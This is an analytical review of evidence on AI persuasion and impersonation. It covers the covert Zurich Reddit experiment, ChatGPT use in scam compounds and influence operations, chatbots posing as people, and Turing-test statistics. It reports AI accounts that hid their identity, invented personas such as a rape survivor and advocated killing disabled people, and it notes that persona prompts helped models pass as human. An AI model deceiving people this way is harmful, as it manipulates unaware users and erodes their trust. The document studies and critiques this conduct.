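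The researchers partly addressed this by ranking their accounts against individual users who had written at least 30 comments in the previous year. The personalised replies outperformed 99 percent of these users, and 98 percent of the experts among them, who had earned at least 30 deltas. This makes it hard to attribute the whole gap to lazy commenters, although experts also choose which posts to reply to. The Atlantic's *‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’* (2025) adds that the comparison assumes no other commenters were using AI.

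The deleted posts are a bigger worry, because they made up 55 percent of the sample. People can delete a post after reading the replies, so the replies may have influenced which posts were deleted. On the pessimistic assumption that none of the 583 deleted posts had produced a delta, the AI's overall rate would fall from 14.6 to about 6.6 percent if the three conditions were equal in size. The Decoder reports 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, or 7.7 percent, though that count includes comments outside the analysis. Either rate is still more than twice the human one. The AI probably beat the average commenter, but the "three to six times" figure is much less certain.

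A more basic problem is that the experiment had no control group of posts without an AI reply. Someone who gave the AI a delta might otherwise have given one to a human who made the same point later. The experiment counts how often users credited the AI with changing their view, but many of those views might have changed without it.

The results also describe a supervised system, in which human reviewers were meant to catch harmful comments. The draft summary doesn't report how many they rejected. An operator could easily review the 10 to 15 comments a day that the accounts posted, but one posting thousands a day would need a large staff or have to skip review.

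The forum's readers aren't typical either. They come to have their opinions challenged, and they lose nothing by awarding a delta. No one surveyed them a month later to see whether the new view had lasted. Some members also asked whether the researchers could be sure the posters were human, according to Jaidka and Ahmed.

According to the draft summary, users never raised concerns about AI during the experiment. Some may have suspected an account but kept quiet to avoid breaking a forum rule, which weakens this as evidence that the accounts passed as human. When the moderators revealed the experiment in CMV Mod Team's *META* (2025), they had to reassure members that the rule did not stop them from discussing the fake accounts there.

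Reddit also detected the accounts more readily than its users did. *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025) reports that Reddit shadow-banned 21 of the 34 accounts within two weeks, hiding their posts from everyone else, so only 13 lasted. Reddit may have reacted to how the accounts behaved rather than to AI-written text.

### The dispute over consent

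The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended. The moderators replied that they would have refused permission because the forum bans undisclosed AI. They filed a complaint and asked the university to advise against publication. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level".

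In their defence, the researchers argued that a study of consenting participants cannot show how people behave when they are unaware that someone is trying to persuade them, as they would be with a real manipulator. They said they had checked every comment for harm and thought the subject important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. They later offered a "full and deeply felt apology", according to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*.

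404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the university's ethics committee called the study "exceptionally challenging" beforehand. The committee gave the researchers non-binding advice to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and obey the platform's rules.

After the complaint, the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but described the risks as minimal and opposed suppressing the results. The researchers then decided not to publish. The university later told Swissinfo that the lead researcher had left before the experiment began and that the researchers were responsible for it.

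Several details weaken the researchers' defence. According to the CMV Mod Team, the researchers switched from the values-based arguments that the committee had reviewed to personalised ones without consulting it again. 404 Media found that the researchers' instructions to the model that profiled users falsely stated that those users had given informed consent. The Decoder found that one account had argued for killing people born with severe disabilities, although the researchers maintained that no comment advocated a harmful position.

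The harm may extend beyond the people who received replies. According to Retraction Watch, Sara Gilbert, a researcher at Cornell University, asked whether members would still trust that they were talking to people, and whether the forum could serve its purpose without that trust. Inventing a rape survivor is particularly damaging because it gives readers a reason to doubt real survivors.

The Zurich researchers were right that people may behave differently when they know they are in a study, but they went too far in claiming they had to do without consent. Gressel and colleagues, like Velez and colleagues, hid an agent's purpose from people who had agreed to take part in a study. Both designs are somewhat less realistic than the Zurich experiment, but the Zurich paper was withdrawn, so outsiders will probably never be able to check its main result properly.

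### Why the two results differ

The two experiments measured different things, so their results do not contradict each other. A delta means that a poster credited one reply with changing their view, at least a little. The 0.034 is the average for a whole group, compared with people who had used an unmodified assistant.

The Reddit accounts also had a much easier task. Posters who ask for counterarguments probably read the replies, so nearly all of them would have seen the AI comments. The typical AI comment had 226 words, about the same length as the persuasive text in the open conversation run by Velez and colleagues and four times as long as their hidden mentions. Posing as a person may also have helped, but neither experiment compared hiding the AI's identity with disclosing it.

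An operator can copy the Reddit approach by looking for people who want to argue. That solves the problem of exposure but limits reach, since the experiment yielded only 1,061 suitable posts in four months on one of Reddit's largest forums. A popular assistant reaches millions of users, but most of them want help with something else.

### What a decisive field study would need

A better study would randomly assign people to meet an AI that poses as a person, the same AI labeled as an AI, a human persuader, or no persuader. Comparing the first two groups would show how much hiding the AI's identity adds to its influence, and the group without a persuader would show how many opinions change anyway. Participants would agree beforehand to a long study that might involve deception, without being told when or about what they might be deceived, and the platform would have to permit it.

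The researchers would log every exposure. They would also measure opinions some weeks later, in a survey with no obvious connection to the conversations, and record at least one real action, such as signing a petition.

To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true vote change of one percentage point with a two-sided test, such a study would need roughly 37,000 people in its final survey, and more if they were divided among four groups. The eight-week experiment had 2,566 people in its final survey, and its estimated vote change had a standard error, or typical random error, of 1.36 percentage points. Researchers would need to cut that to about 0.36, and the error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size.

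## Judging the evidence from real scams and influence campaigns

Nobody can run that kind of field study on criminals or government propagandists. Outsiders learn about their use of AI mainly from interviews with people who worked for them, AI companies' reports on accounts they have banned, and official figures on crimes and losses.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

Insiders can describe how an operation divides its work and which tools its staff use. They know less about other operations, and researchers can interview only those who have got out or are willing to talk.

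An AI company that bans an account can read what the user typed and what the model replied, so it has firm evidence of the tasks the model did. It usually can't see whether anyone sent the text or whether a victim paid, and it can't see what the same people do with other companies' models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. If the user had not come back, OpenAI might have counted the refusal as a success.

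Loss figures rarely show how much of the loss AI caused. Gressel and colleagues cite an estimate that criminals laundered more than $75 billion in stolen cryptocurrency through scam-linked accounts in four years. Victims seldom know whether a person or a program wrote to them, so they can't tell the police. Even a complete record of AI use wouldn't show how much it added to losses. If an operation whose workers all use ChatGPT steals $1 million in a month and would have stolen $900,000 without it, AI accounts for $100,000 of the loss, but nobody can observe the $900,000. Court cases provide little of the missing evidence, since the authorities catch fewer than 0.05 percent of perpetrators, according to another estimate in the same paper.

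### What scam insiders described

Between 2022 and 2025, Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders who had worked in romance-baiting operations in Southeast Asia. Of the 145, 115 were low-level workers, mostly survivors of trafficking, and 30 had more senior or specialised roles, such as team leader, money launderer or AI specialist. The researchers found them through charities, survivor networks and their own contacts. For safety, they took written notes instead of recording the interviews. Two researchers coded the same subset of interviews and agreed well (kappa 0.82), which shows that they interpreted the notes similarly but not that the accounts were accurate.

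The paper's best-known figure is that 87 percent of scam labour consists of conversational tasks that a language model could take over. This comes from one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, where about 260 found targets and built rapport with them, while about 40 handled the final theft, management, money laundering and technology. Trafficked workers sketched the division's floor plans, and its human resources staff confirmed the staffing numbers. The researchers identified more than 500 suspected scam sites, so the share may be quite different elsewhere. The split between junior and senior work is better supported, because insiders from other places also described junior workers passing a trusting victim on to senior staff.

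From late 2024 the researchers asked in more detail about AI. All 34 people interviewed in this period said they used ChatGPT in their daily work, and 30 mentioned virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location. Their managers had told them to avoid Chinese models for fear of government surveillance. The 34 were not a random sample, and some may have worked for the same organisation, so the result shows that ChatGPT use was well established but not how common it was across the industry.

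Workers copied a target's messages into ChatGPT and pasted its answer back into the chat. They routinely used it to polish their tone, translate, and draft replies from the chat history. Fewer than 35 percent described attempts at automation, such as generating varied "wrong number" messages or helping one worker answer several targets at once. An AI specialist at one syndicate said of language models, "It saves us time and makes our scripts more convincing." An insider can easily observe the time saved, but showing that the scripts are more convincing would require comparing them with scripts written without AI.

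Gressel and colleagues had heard of operations that automated first contact, but of none that had fully automated the weeks of building rapport or a whole scam. Insiders consistently said that the final theft was too important to leave to a program. The theft is short, and a mistake during it can waste weeks of work.

### Whether coerced labour is still cheaper

Insiders said cost was the main obstacle to automation. They said trafficked workers were still cheaper than paying for an API, which lets software send text to a company's model and receive the reply automatically. The researchers report this as the insiders' view, not their own calculation.

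A rough calculation shows why the claim was plausible. Suppose an agent sends each target 100 short messages a day, and for each message the model reads 3,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of instructions and chat history and writes 50. In early 2025, leading commercial models cost roughly $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written. Each target would then cost about $0.90 a day for reading and $0.08 for writing, or about $1 in total. Replacing a worker who handles 30 conversations would cost about $30 a day, which may well be more than a criminal organisation spends on someone it houses in a dormitory and charges for amenities.

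At a tenth of those prices, the same work would cost $3 a day. Gressel and colleagues noted that API prices were already falling, and the price of a given level of ability has dropped steeply since. An operator can also run a small downloadable model without per-message fees. On fees alone, coerced labour is therefore probably no longer cheaper than using a model, though there appears to be no published comparison from late 2026 that uses a scam organisation's real costs. Such a comparison would also need to include the software around the model, replacements for banned accounts, and victims lost through the agent's mistakes.

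The practices of scam organisations are some evidence of what they find worthwhile. One Cambodian operation that OpenAI exposed in 2026 was still advertising for human "chatters", with flights, meals and accommodation included. Another paid for API access to automate part of its chats but kept human staff for the rest. Neither case settles whether software costs less than human staff, because an organisation that already holds hundreds of workers may keep using them even if a new competitor would start with software.

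### Scam operations that used ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (31 July 2026) describes the operation that was hiring chatters. OpenAI began investigating after a lead from WhatsApp. The operation was probably based in or around Poipet, a Cambodian city on the Thai border. The scammers combined fake romances, investments and gambling bonuses, and posed as police officers demanding fines.

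Scammers used ChatGPT to create false identities, write and translate messages, and produce images of forged passports, legal notices and trading screens. Some also used it to draft staff announcements and keep records of workers' debts and disciplinary fines. OpenAI describes scammers generating WhatsApp and Telegram conversations with the model, but not a chatbot that sent the messages by itself, so its account fits the copy-and-paste work that insiders described. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) lists similar uses, including scripts, impersonation and translation, by networks that probably operated from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria.

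There is much less evidence of harm. OpenAI concluded from the scammers' own messages that the operation "may have interacted with hundreds of targets". Users mentioned individual victims who had lost thousands of dollars, but the company could not verify this and did not know the total. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* merged the two statements into "evidence of hundreds of victims losing thousands of dollars". But OpenAI's number would include targets who ignored the message they received and lost nothing.

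OpenAI's February report has a similar problem in its account of "Date Bait", the operation that paid for API access. An opening summary describes the scam as "likely defrauding hundreds of victims a month", but the section on impact gives only unverified figures of hundreds of targets at a time and thousands of dollars in earnings a day. The report also converts a demand for 20.5 million rupiah to $12,000, although at about 17,000 rupiah to the dollar it is roughly $1,200. It is safer to check losses in such reports against the original amounts before quoting them.

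Outside confirmation makes a case stronger. The same February report describes scammers who posed as lawyers and offered to recover money lost in earlier frauds. They used ChatGPT most often to translate messages to and from their targets. The FBI and at least one law firm that the scammers had impersonated published warnings about the scam, which confirm that it reached the public but don't show how much the translations contributed.

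### Russian and Iranian influence campaigns

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (8 October 2026) describes two political campaigns. The Russian one, which the company calls Dark Clark, mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. Its operators ran a supposed research institute, the Social Research Center, through an invented director named Mia Clark. The centre's local employees apparently did not know whom they were working for. Lautman reports in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (2026) that the centre published more than 60 articles, many of them original research. OpenAI's August report, *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), described ChatGPT accounts from Russia that promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described expert community in Israel. Lautman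 reports that this institute published copied research.

Dark Clark's operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports for a superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). They also used it to write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings (Antoniuk, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, 2026). But in most cases OpenAI did not see them use its models to create campaign content, and none of these sources describes the model conversing with a target.

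The campaign reached the public. During protests in Bolivia in May 2026, the operators released a fake recording in which a supposed employee of the state water company warned that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, reports that the government issued an official denial. OpenAI rated the campaign's spread into public discussion 5 out of 6, its highest rating for any operation it had disrupted.

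The evidence for some of the operators' other successes comes from the operators themselves. They told their superiors that they had posed as education officials in Lima and got schools to hold events featuring Stepan Bandera, a controversial Ukrainian nationalist. OpenAI found matching stories in the Peruvian and Polish press, some of which quoted a Polish member of the European Parliament. The press coverage is therefore well established, but the claim that schools sent back photographs of the events, which Lautman repeats, comes from the operators. They also took credit for events they had nothing to do with. Scammers who report to a boss have the same motive to exaggerate, so there is reason to distrust the victim counts in their chats too.

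In the Iranian campaign, the operators used ChatGPT to improve long articles about the US-Iran conflict and to write emails offering them to editors. They used seven invented journalists and placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. One outlet had nearly two million Facebook followers, but that is weak evidence of how many people read the articles. The operators also generated batches of social media comments, which drew few likes or replies. OpenAI rated the articles 4 and the comments 2.

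Most of the reach in both campaigns came from institutions that people already trusted or paid attention to. According to *Bot Mutiny*, OpenAI has exposed 30 covert campaigns in two and a half years, and those that got into real news outlets tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts. Graphika's *Cheap Tricks* found that some AI-assisted campaigns depend on cheap, mass-produced content and get very little engagement. In one campaign OpenAI described in February, some AI-written posts got tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch got almost none, probably because the accounts that posted them differed in popularity.

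These ratings and view counts are evidence of reach, which is only one factor in estimating an operator's effect on a population. Nobody surveyed the people reached and compared them with a control group. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, concludes that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns but that their influence on public opinion remains in question. These campaigns also mostly published text for people to read. In the experiments where models shifted opinions the most, they held long, two-way conversations with participants, so the failure of a campaign that used AI-written comments is weak evidence that a conversational agent would fail.

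### Agents that pose as people without a human operator

Date Bait is the best-documented case of criminals using an automated agent. The scammers advertised a dating and escort service on social media to Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. The advertisements linked to a chatbot instructed to pose as a flirtatious receptionist. It asked each man what kind of woman and relationship he wanted, then sent him to Telegram. There, automated software and human workers using ChatGPT both chatted with him until a "mentor" took over and pressed him to pay for a series of tasks.

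The evidence that a program posed as a person and talked to targets is strong, because OpenAI had identified the API customer. But the case does not show that an agent can carry out a long fraud alone. The chatbot only had to keep up the pretence for a short exchange with men who had answered an advertisement, and humans took part in the later stages. OpenAI also thinks the targeted advertisements were a key reason people engaged with the scam.

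A second case is a group of accounts on X that flirt with strangers and promote pages on OnlyFans, where subscribers pay for contact with performers. Álvaro Martínez Majado, a developer, tested several and shared the results in Malwarebytes' *Flirty OnlyFans promoters on X may be using AI to appear human* (2026). Different accounts asked the same questions in the same order and claimed to live in his city, which suggests a script. But one obeyed an instruction written in hexadecimal, which encodes each letter as a pair of digits or letters. Another was asked for exactly 12 characters, answered "Imnotabotfr", which has 11, and then noticed the mistake.

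Miscounting letters is typical of language models, and a simple scripted bot would be unlikely to decode hexadecimal. But a human worker could have pasted both messages into a chatbot, as workers in scam compounds do. Malwarebytes accepts that the evidence is not definitive and suggests the accounts combine a fixed script with a language model.

Some commercial agencies have used chatbots to impersonate real people. Digital Watch's *AI chatbots impersonate OnlyFans creators* reported in 2024 that NEO Agency, which managed about 70 performers, used a chatbot called FlirtFlow for half of them. The chatbot made small talk with subscribers who believed they were paying for a performer's attention. The site's terms prohibited this. The evidence that the agency used the chatbot is fairly good, but it does not show how often staff stepped in.

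An automated agent does not necessarily use a language model. In *TBTrackerX*, Akhtar, Masood and colleagues studied bots on X that reply only when a post contains particular keywords and then try to obtain payments or financial credentials. These bots follow scripts, much as CyberLover did. The grades in the table concern whether an automated agent really posed as a person, not whether it succeeded.

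| Case | What ran without a human | Main evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date Bait | First contact and part of the later chat | The company that supplied the model | Strong |
| Chatbots for OnlyFans performers | Small talk with subscribers | News reports on one agency | Moderate |
| Flirtatious accounts on X | Possibly most of the chat | One investigator's tests and screenshots | Weak to moderate |
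| Keyword bots on X | Scripted replies to posts | Systematic data collection | Strong for automation, but no evidence of a language model |
| A complete romance-baiting scam | Nothing reported | Interviews up to 2025 | No documented case |

The last row is weaker evidence than it looks that fully automated operations don't exist. Such an operation would employ few people who could later escape and talk to researchers, and if it ran a downloaded model, it would have no account for an AI company to ban. So the methods that have produced most of the evidence so far are least likely to find the most automated operations.

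### What lawful operators collect

Companion apps and general assistants also receive intimate information, usually with no fraud involved. OpenAI's reports on scammers show how much an operator can see. The company's investigators could read users' questions about their taxes, notes on salaries and debts, and discussions of immigration status. Ordinary customers enter the same kinds of information. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a small team at the company that searches through millions of ChatGPT messages for disturbing content and cannot keep up. One person who did this work felt as if she were reading people's diaries for a living.

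Companies usually say they need to collect users' personal data for safety, better models or a more personal service. Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use people's conversations with its AI to choose the content and advertisements they see. It said it would not use conversations about subjects such as health, religion or politics to target advertisements.

Regulators have concentrated on whether users understand and can control what happens to their data. In 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined the company behind Replika, a companion app, €5 million for processing users' data without a proper legal basis and doing too little to check their ages. That September, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies that offer companion-style chatbots, including Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they make money from engagement and how they use or share personal information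 from conversations. The order was a request for information, not a finding that any of them had broken the law.

Users can in principle look up the purpose of these apps, unlike that of the agents in the scams. But a company that promises in its privacy policy not to use conversations about health may still be allowed to use a chat about sleep, meals and missed work, and a model could infer from that chat that the user is ill.

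## Running a Turing test and reading its score

A Turing test measures how well an agent passes as human when the other person is looking for a machine, whereas the targets of the Date Bait scam had no particular reason to doubt that its receptionist was human. The result is usually a single percentage, which means little without knowing how the test was designed and how many games were played.

### Turing's game and his forecast

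*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) begins with a game for three people. A man and a woman sit out of sight and send typewritten answers to an interrogator, who has to work out which is which. The man tries to pass as the woman, and the woman tries to help the interrogator. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would "decide wrongly as often" as before. He proposed this question to replace "Can machines think?". In most modern versions, the machine and the hidden person both claim to be human.

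Turing also predicted that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes of questioning. This forecast is separate from his criterion, as *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) points out, but many people have turned it into a pass mark, so that a machine passes if it fools 30 percent of interrogators. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Turing set no length for the game and no number of games. In 1952 he predicted that a machine would need at least another 100 years to pass, so he can't have thought that fooling 30 percent of interrogators by about 2000 would be enough.

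The 30 percent mark also makes little statistical sense. Someone guessing at random in 100 games would get about 50 right and would rarely get more than 60. An interrogator who gets 70 right can clearly tell the machine from the human.

The best-known use of this mark was in June 2014, when the University of Reading announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test at an event in London. The chatbot played a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy and convinced 10 of 30 judges, or 33 percent, in five-minute conversations. The boy's age and limited English excused ignorance and odd replies, much as the role of therapist did for ELIZA. With only 30 judges, the 95 percent confidence interval was about 19 to 51 percent. The headline figure also did not show how often the judges mistook real people for machines, which readers would need for comparison.

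### One witness or two

Turing's 1950 game is a three-party test in which an interrogator questions two witnesses and has to choose between them. In a 1952 radio discussion, *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?*, he described a two-party form in which each juror questions one hidden witness, sometimes a real man, and decides whether it is a machine. Turing saw that jurors might call every witness a machine to avoid the embarrassment of mistaking one for a person.

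Two-party tests are easy to run on a large scale. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026) describes an online game, Human or Not?, in which more than 1.5 million people chatted for two minutes with a person or a bot. Players identified their partner correctly 68 percent of the time overall, but only 60 percent when it was a bot.

The right comparison for a machine's score in a two-party test is how often interrogators call real people human. A score of 50 percent has no special meaning, because interrogators can call as many witnesses human as they like. In an earlier two-party study by Cameron Jones, Benjamin Bergen and two colleagues, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, interrogators judged GPT-4o to be human 77 percent of the time and real people 71 percent. A machine that scored 60 percent in that study would have been 11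 points below real people, even though its score may seem better than chance.

Jones and Bergen (2026) say in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* that the three-party form is harder for a machine. Interrogators know that exactly one witness is human, so a machine gains nothing from those who would call everyone human. Interrogators can also compare the machine with a real person answering at the same time, instead of with their own idea of how people talk, so a machine may seem plausible and still lose. In earlier three-party tests with older language models, interrogators picked out the machine more than 90 percent of the time.

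### Choices in the design

Jones and Bergen released their study as a preprint in 2025 and published it in *PNAS* in May 2026 with an extra experiment. Nearly 500 people took part in total. Their design shows the decisions that anyone running a Turing test has to make.

The researchers recruited 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 workers on Prolific. Each person played four rounds as interrogator and four as the human witness. The students were harder to fool, perhaps because they could ask each other about campus slang and lunch spots. Interrogators' age, knowledge of language models and how often they used chatbots did not consistently predict their accuracy. The researchers did not recruit experts or tell participants after each round whether they had been right, so the results apply to untrained people.

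**How long the game lasts.** Games in the first two experiments lasted up to five minutes, with at most 300 characters per message. The median conversation had eight messages, enough for about four questions to each witness.

Both human and machine witnesses had to convince the interrogator that they were human. The models received the same instructions as the human participants, along with recent news and facts that participants would share, such as the current course list. Some models also received a prompt to play an introverted young person familiar with internet culture. The researchers chose this prompt after trying five prompts and seven models, so its results show what a well-prepared agent can do. They concede that the human witnesses, who had no character to play, might have matched the best model if given one.

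**Which systems to compare.** If interrogators simply guessed, every machine would score 50 percent and appear to pass. The researchers therefore included ELIZA, which attentive interrogators should recognize as a machine, and GPT-4o without a persona.

### What the interrogators chose

Overall, interrogators chose GPT-4.5 as the human 73 percent of the time with the persona prompt and 36 percent without it. They chose LLaMa-3.1-405B, which anyone can download, 56 percent of the time with the prompt and 38 percent without it. ELIZA scored 23 percent and GPT-4o 21 percent. The table gives the number of games in which interrogators chose the machine.

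| Machine witness | Students | Prolific workers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 74 of 107 (69%) | 111 of 147 (76%) |
| LLaMa with persona | 49 of 108 (45%) | 90 of 139 (65%) |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 18 of 65 (28%) | 32 of 76 (42%) |
| LLaMa without persona | 14 of 53 (26%) | 33 of 70 (47%) |
| ELIZA | 11 of 60 (18%) | 20 of 73 (27%) |
| GPT-4o without persona | 9 of 54 (17%) | 18 of 71 (25%) |

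ELIZA's 23 percent is surprisingly high for a program from the 1960s. If everyone who judged it human was guessing, about 46 percent of the verdicts in its games were guesses, since a guess would pick ELIZA half the time. But some people picked it because they thought an AI would not be so rude or sarcastic. Guessing also can't explain GPT-4.5's result, because guesses pull a score toward 50 percent but not past it.

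The persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's score, which is another reason to test the finished agent and not just the model. Both models' overall scores without a persona would still exceed the supposed 30 percent mark, even though the students identified the human in nearly three-quarters of the no-persona games.

### What counts as passing

Researchers usually say that a machine passes a three-party test if interrogators do no better than chance. This is a weaker claim than saying the machine matches humans, and weaker still than saying interrogators choose it more often than humans. For example, students chose the LLaMa model with a persona in 49 of 108 games, which is close enough to half to pass, although they chose the human more often.

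If the students had guessed at random, they would have chosen the model in 54 of the 108 games on average, with a standard deviation of √(108 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 5.2 games. They chose it in five fewer games than that, a gap of 0.96 standard deviations. Guessing would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about a third of the time (p = 0.34). A one-sided test for scores below 50 percent gives a p-value of about 0.17. Jones and Bergen report 0.08, which does not fit their test statistic, but with either value the students did not clearly beat chance, so the model passed.

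This does not show that the model matched humans. The 95 percent interval for its score runs from about 36 to 55 percent, so the students' true accuracy could be as high as 64 percent. To show a match, researchers would have to choose a range beforehand, such as 45 to 55 percent, and the whole interval would have to fit inside it. Even with a score of exactly 50 percent, that would take nearly 400 games.

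The usual criterion therefore makes it easier to pass in a small study. GPT-4.5 without a persona "passed" with the Prolific workers with a score of 42 percent because 76 games were too few to rule out guessing. In a study of ten games, interrogators would have to be right in at least nine for their success to be significant on an ordinary two-sided test.

However, a small sample makes it harder to show that interrogators prefer the machine. Students judged GPT-4.5 with a persona to be the human in 74 of 107 games, about four standard deviations above the 53.5 expected from guessing. The confidence interval, 60 to 77 percent, is entirely above one half, which is strong evidence that this model seemed more human than the real witnesses.

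In one sense, a machine with such a high score can be distinguished from a human, because an interrogator who knew about the result could reverse every verdict and be right most of the time. The researchers reply that people also differ in how human they seem, so some real witnesses would beat most others too. They conclude that the test measures how well a witness fits the interrogator's expectations of humans and machines, which can change.

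Turing proposed a slightly different comparison from these. He asked whether a machine would fool interrogators as often as a man posing as a woman does, and that rate need not be 50 percent. A pass by any of these standards also does not show how much harm the machine could do.

### The fifteen-minute replication

Five minutes may be too short for an interrogator to expose a good imitation. Jones and Bergen therefore ran another experiment, in which 205 Prolific workers played 396 games with a fixed length of 15 minutes. The median conversation had 22 messages. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so the researchers used GPT-5 with the same persona prompt.

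Interrogators chose GPT-5 in 89 of 150 games (59 percent), LLaMa in 84 of 151 (56 percent) and ELIZA in 16 of 95 (17 percent). Both language models passed. The interval for GPT-5 runs from about 51 to 67 percent, so interrogators probably preferred it slightly to the real humans, but the evidence for this is much weaker than for GPT-4.5.

The fall from 76 percent for GPT-4.5 to 59 percent for GPT-5 could be due to the extra time, the change of model, or both. LLaMa and ELIZA allow a fairer comparison. Among Prolific workers, LLaMa's score fell from 65 to 56 percent and ELIZA's from 27 to 17. Either drop alone could be due to chance, but together they suggest that extra time helps interrogators a little. Even with the extra time, interrogators could not reliably identify the human when the other witness was LLaMa.

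### Questions that worked

Turing's sample questions included a request for a sonnet, a chess problem and a sum. In his example, the witness takes about 30 seconds to answer the sum and is off by 100. Modern interrogators rarely set such tasks. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent of the five-minute games. They made small talk in 61 percent, asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50 percent, and asked directly whether the witness was human in 19 percent.

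Interrogators were most accurate when they said something bizarre, such as a string of random letters, or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least useful. Language models are trained on many descriptions of experiences such as falling in love, so they can easily generate similar ones.

The interrogators chose their own questions, so those who typed nonsense may have been better at the task anyway. Researchers would have to assign questions at random to find out whether the question itself helps. Students were more accurate than Prolific workers with almost every type of question, which suggests their advantage did not come mainly from asking better ones.

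When interrogators explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned writing style (27 percent), such as a typo or casual wording, and the flow of the conversation (23 percent). Others had only a gut feeling. The most accurate verdicts relied on how directly a witness handled questions, or on a witness lacking knowledge that an AI would have, so a machine has to conceal some of its knowledge to pass.

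### A newer model in Finnish

Bergen argued in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that models can appear human but may be less able to work out how to do so. A later test in *Cultural Competence in Context* (Segersven and Henttonen, 2026) suggests that newer models can do both. The researchers described their planned experiment to ChatGPT 5.2 and had it write its own persona prompt. They added only an instruction to match the length of the human witness's answer.

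The researchers ran the test in Finnish in May 2026 and expected the model to fail. The model had probably seen much less Finnish than English in training, and everyday spoken Finnish differs a lot from the written language. Each of the 36 participants asked a human and the model at least three questions and saw the two answers side by side. Games had no time limit and took 30 to 100 minutes.

In the final verdicts, 17 participants identified the human correctly, 16 chose the model and 3 were undecided. The model passed, but the result is imprecise because there were so few games. Among the 33 who decided, accuracy was 52 percent, with an interval from about 35 to 67 percent. The matched length removed one clue that interrogators might have used. The format also hid any difference in how fast the witnesses typed or whether they would start a new subject themselves.

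The participants' explanations help show why they failed. In 23 of the 178 rounds of questions, they took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human. They were right in 2 of those rounds, wrong in 15 and undecided in 6. They did somewhat better when they looked for signs of a personal life, such as memories and tastes, or for known weaknesses of language models. Many were wrong about what a model can't do, which made them less accurate than random guessing.

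*Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) separates two explanations for such failures. Either the texts contain no difference to find, or they contain one that people miss. The experiments had more than 3,800 participants and used short written answers to questions about stories instead of live chats. Participants saw one answer by a person and one by a GPT model.

People still told AI answers from human ones better than chance, but by a smaller margin with GPT-5 than with GPT-4. On a scale where zero means guessing, their ability to pick out the AI's answer fell from 1.36 to 0.77, and their ability to pick out the human's answer fell from 1.10 to 0.27. A test that asks "Which one is human?" may therefore make interrogators look worse than one that asks "Which one is the AI?". A simple statistical model that used features such as typos, punctuation and length still separated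 GPT-5's answers from human ones with 92.5 percent accuracy, so people missed differences that the model could detect.

### Group discussions and imitations of one person

On social media, people often read a whole discussion without joining in. In *The Collective Turing Test*, Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025) showed 203 people pairs of Reddit-style discussions on the same subject, one written by real users and the other entirely by a language model. The models were given only a minimal prompt and no individual characters to play.

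Participants mistook the artificial discussion for the real one in 39 percent of 1,205 judgments. Llama 3 70B fooled them more often (44 percent) than GPT-4o did (34 percent). The researchers write that 39 percent exceeds the traditional 30 percent threshold for passing, but that threshold is a misreading of Turing's forecast. Participants chose correctly 61 percent of the time, well above the 50 percent expected by chance, so the models failed by the usual standard for a choice between two options. Some participants complained that the AI comments were too long, although the researchers had told the models to match the length of the human ones. The comments may have felt long because they conveyed less in the same number of words.

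Di Maio and colleagues put 17 people and 19 agents, which ran on fairly small models, in shared chat rooms. Groups of four talked for three minutes, and then each participant, human or machine, had to say which of the others were human. The researchers report an accuracy of 72 percent for the human judges and compare it with 12.5 percent, the chance of labelling all three other participants correctly by guessing.

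Their other figures suggest this comparison is wrong. The human judges recognised 66 percent of the humans, and half of the participants they called human were machines. For every 100 humans, they therefore missed 34 and wrongly called 66 machines human, a total of 100 errors. If all these figures come from the same set of judgments, an error rate of 28 percent means that about 28 percent of the participants were human. Someone who called everybody a machine would then also have been right 72 percent of the time, so the experiment may not show that people could identify the machines at all.

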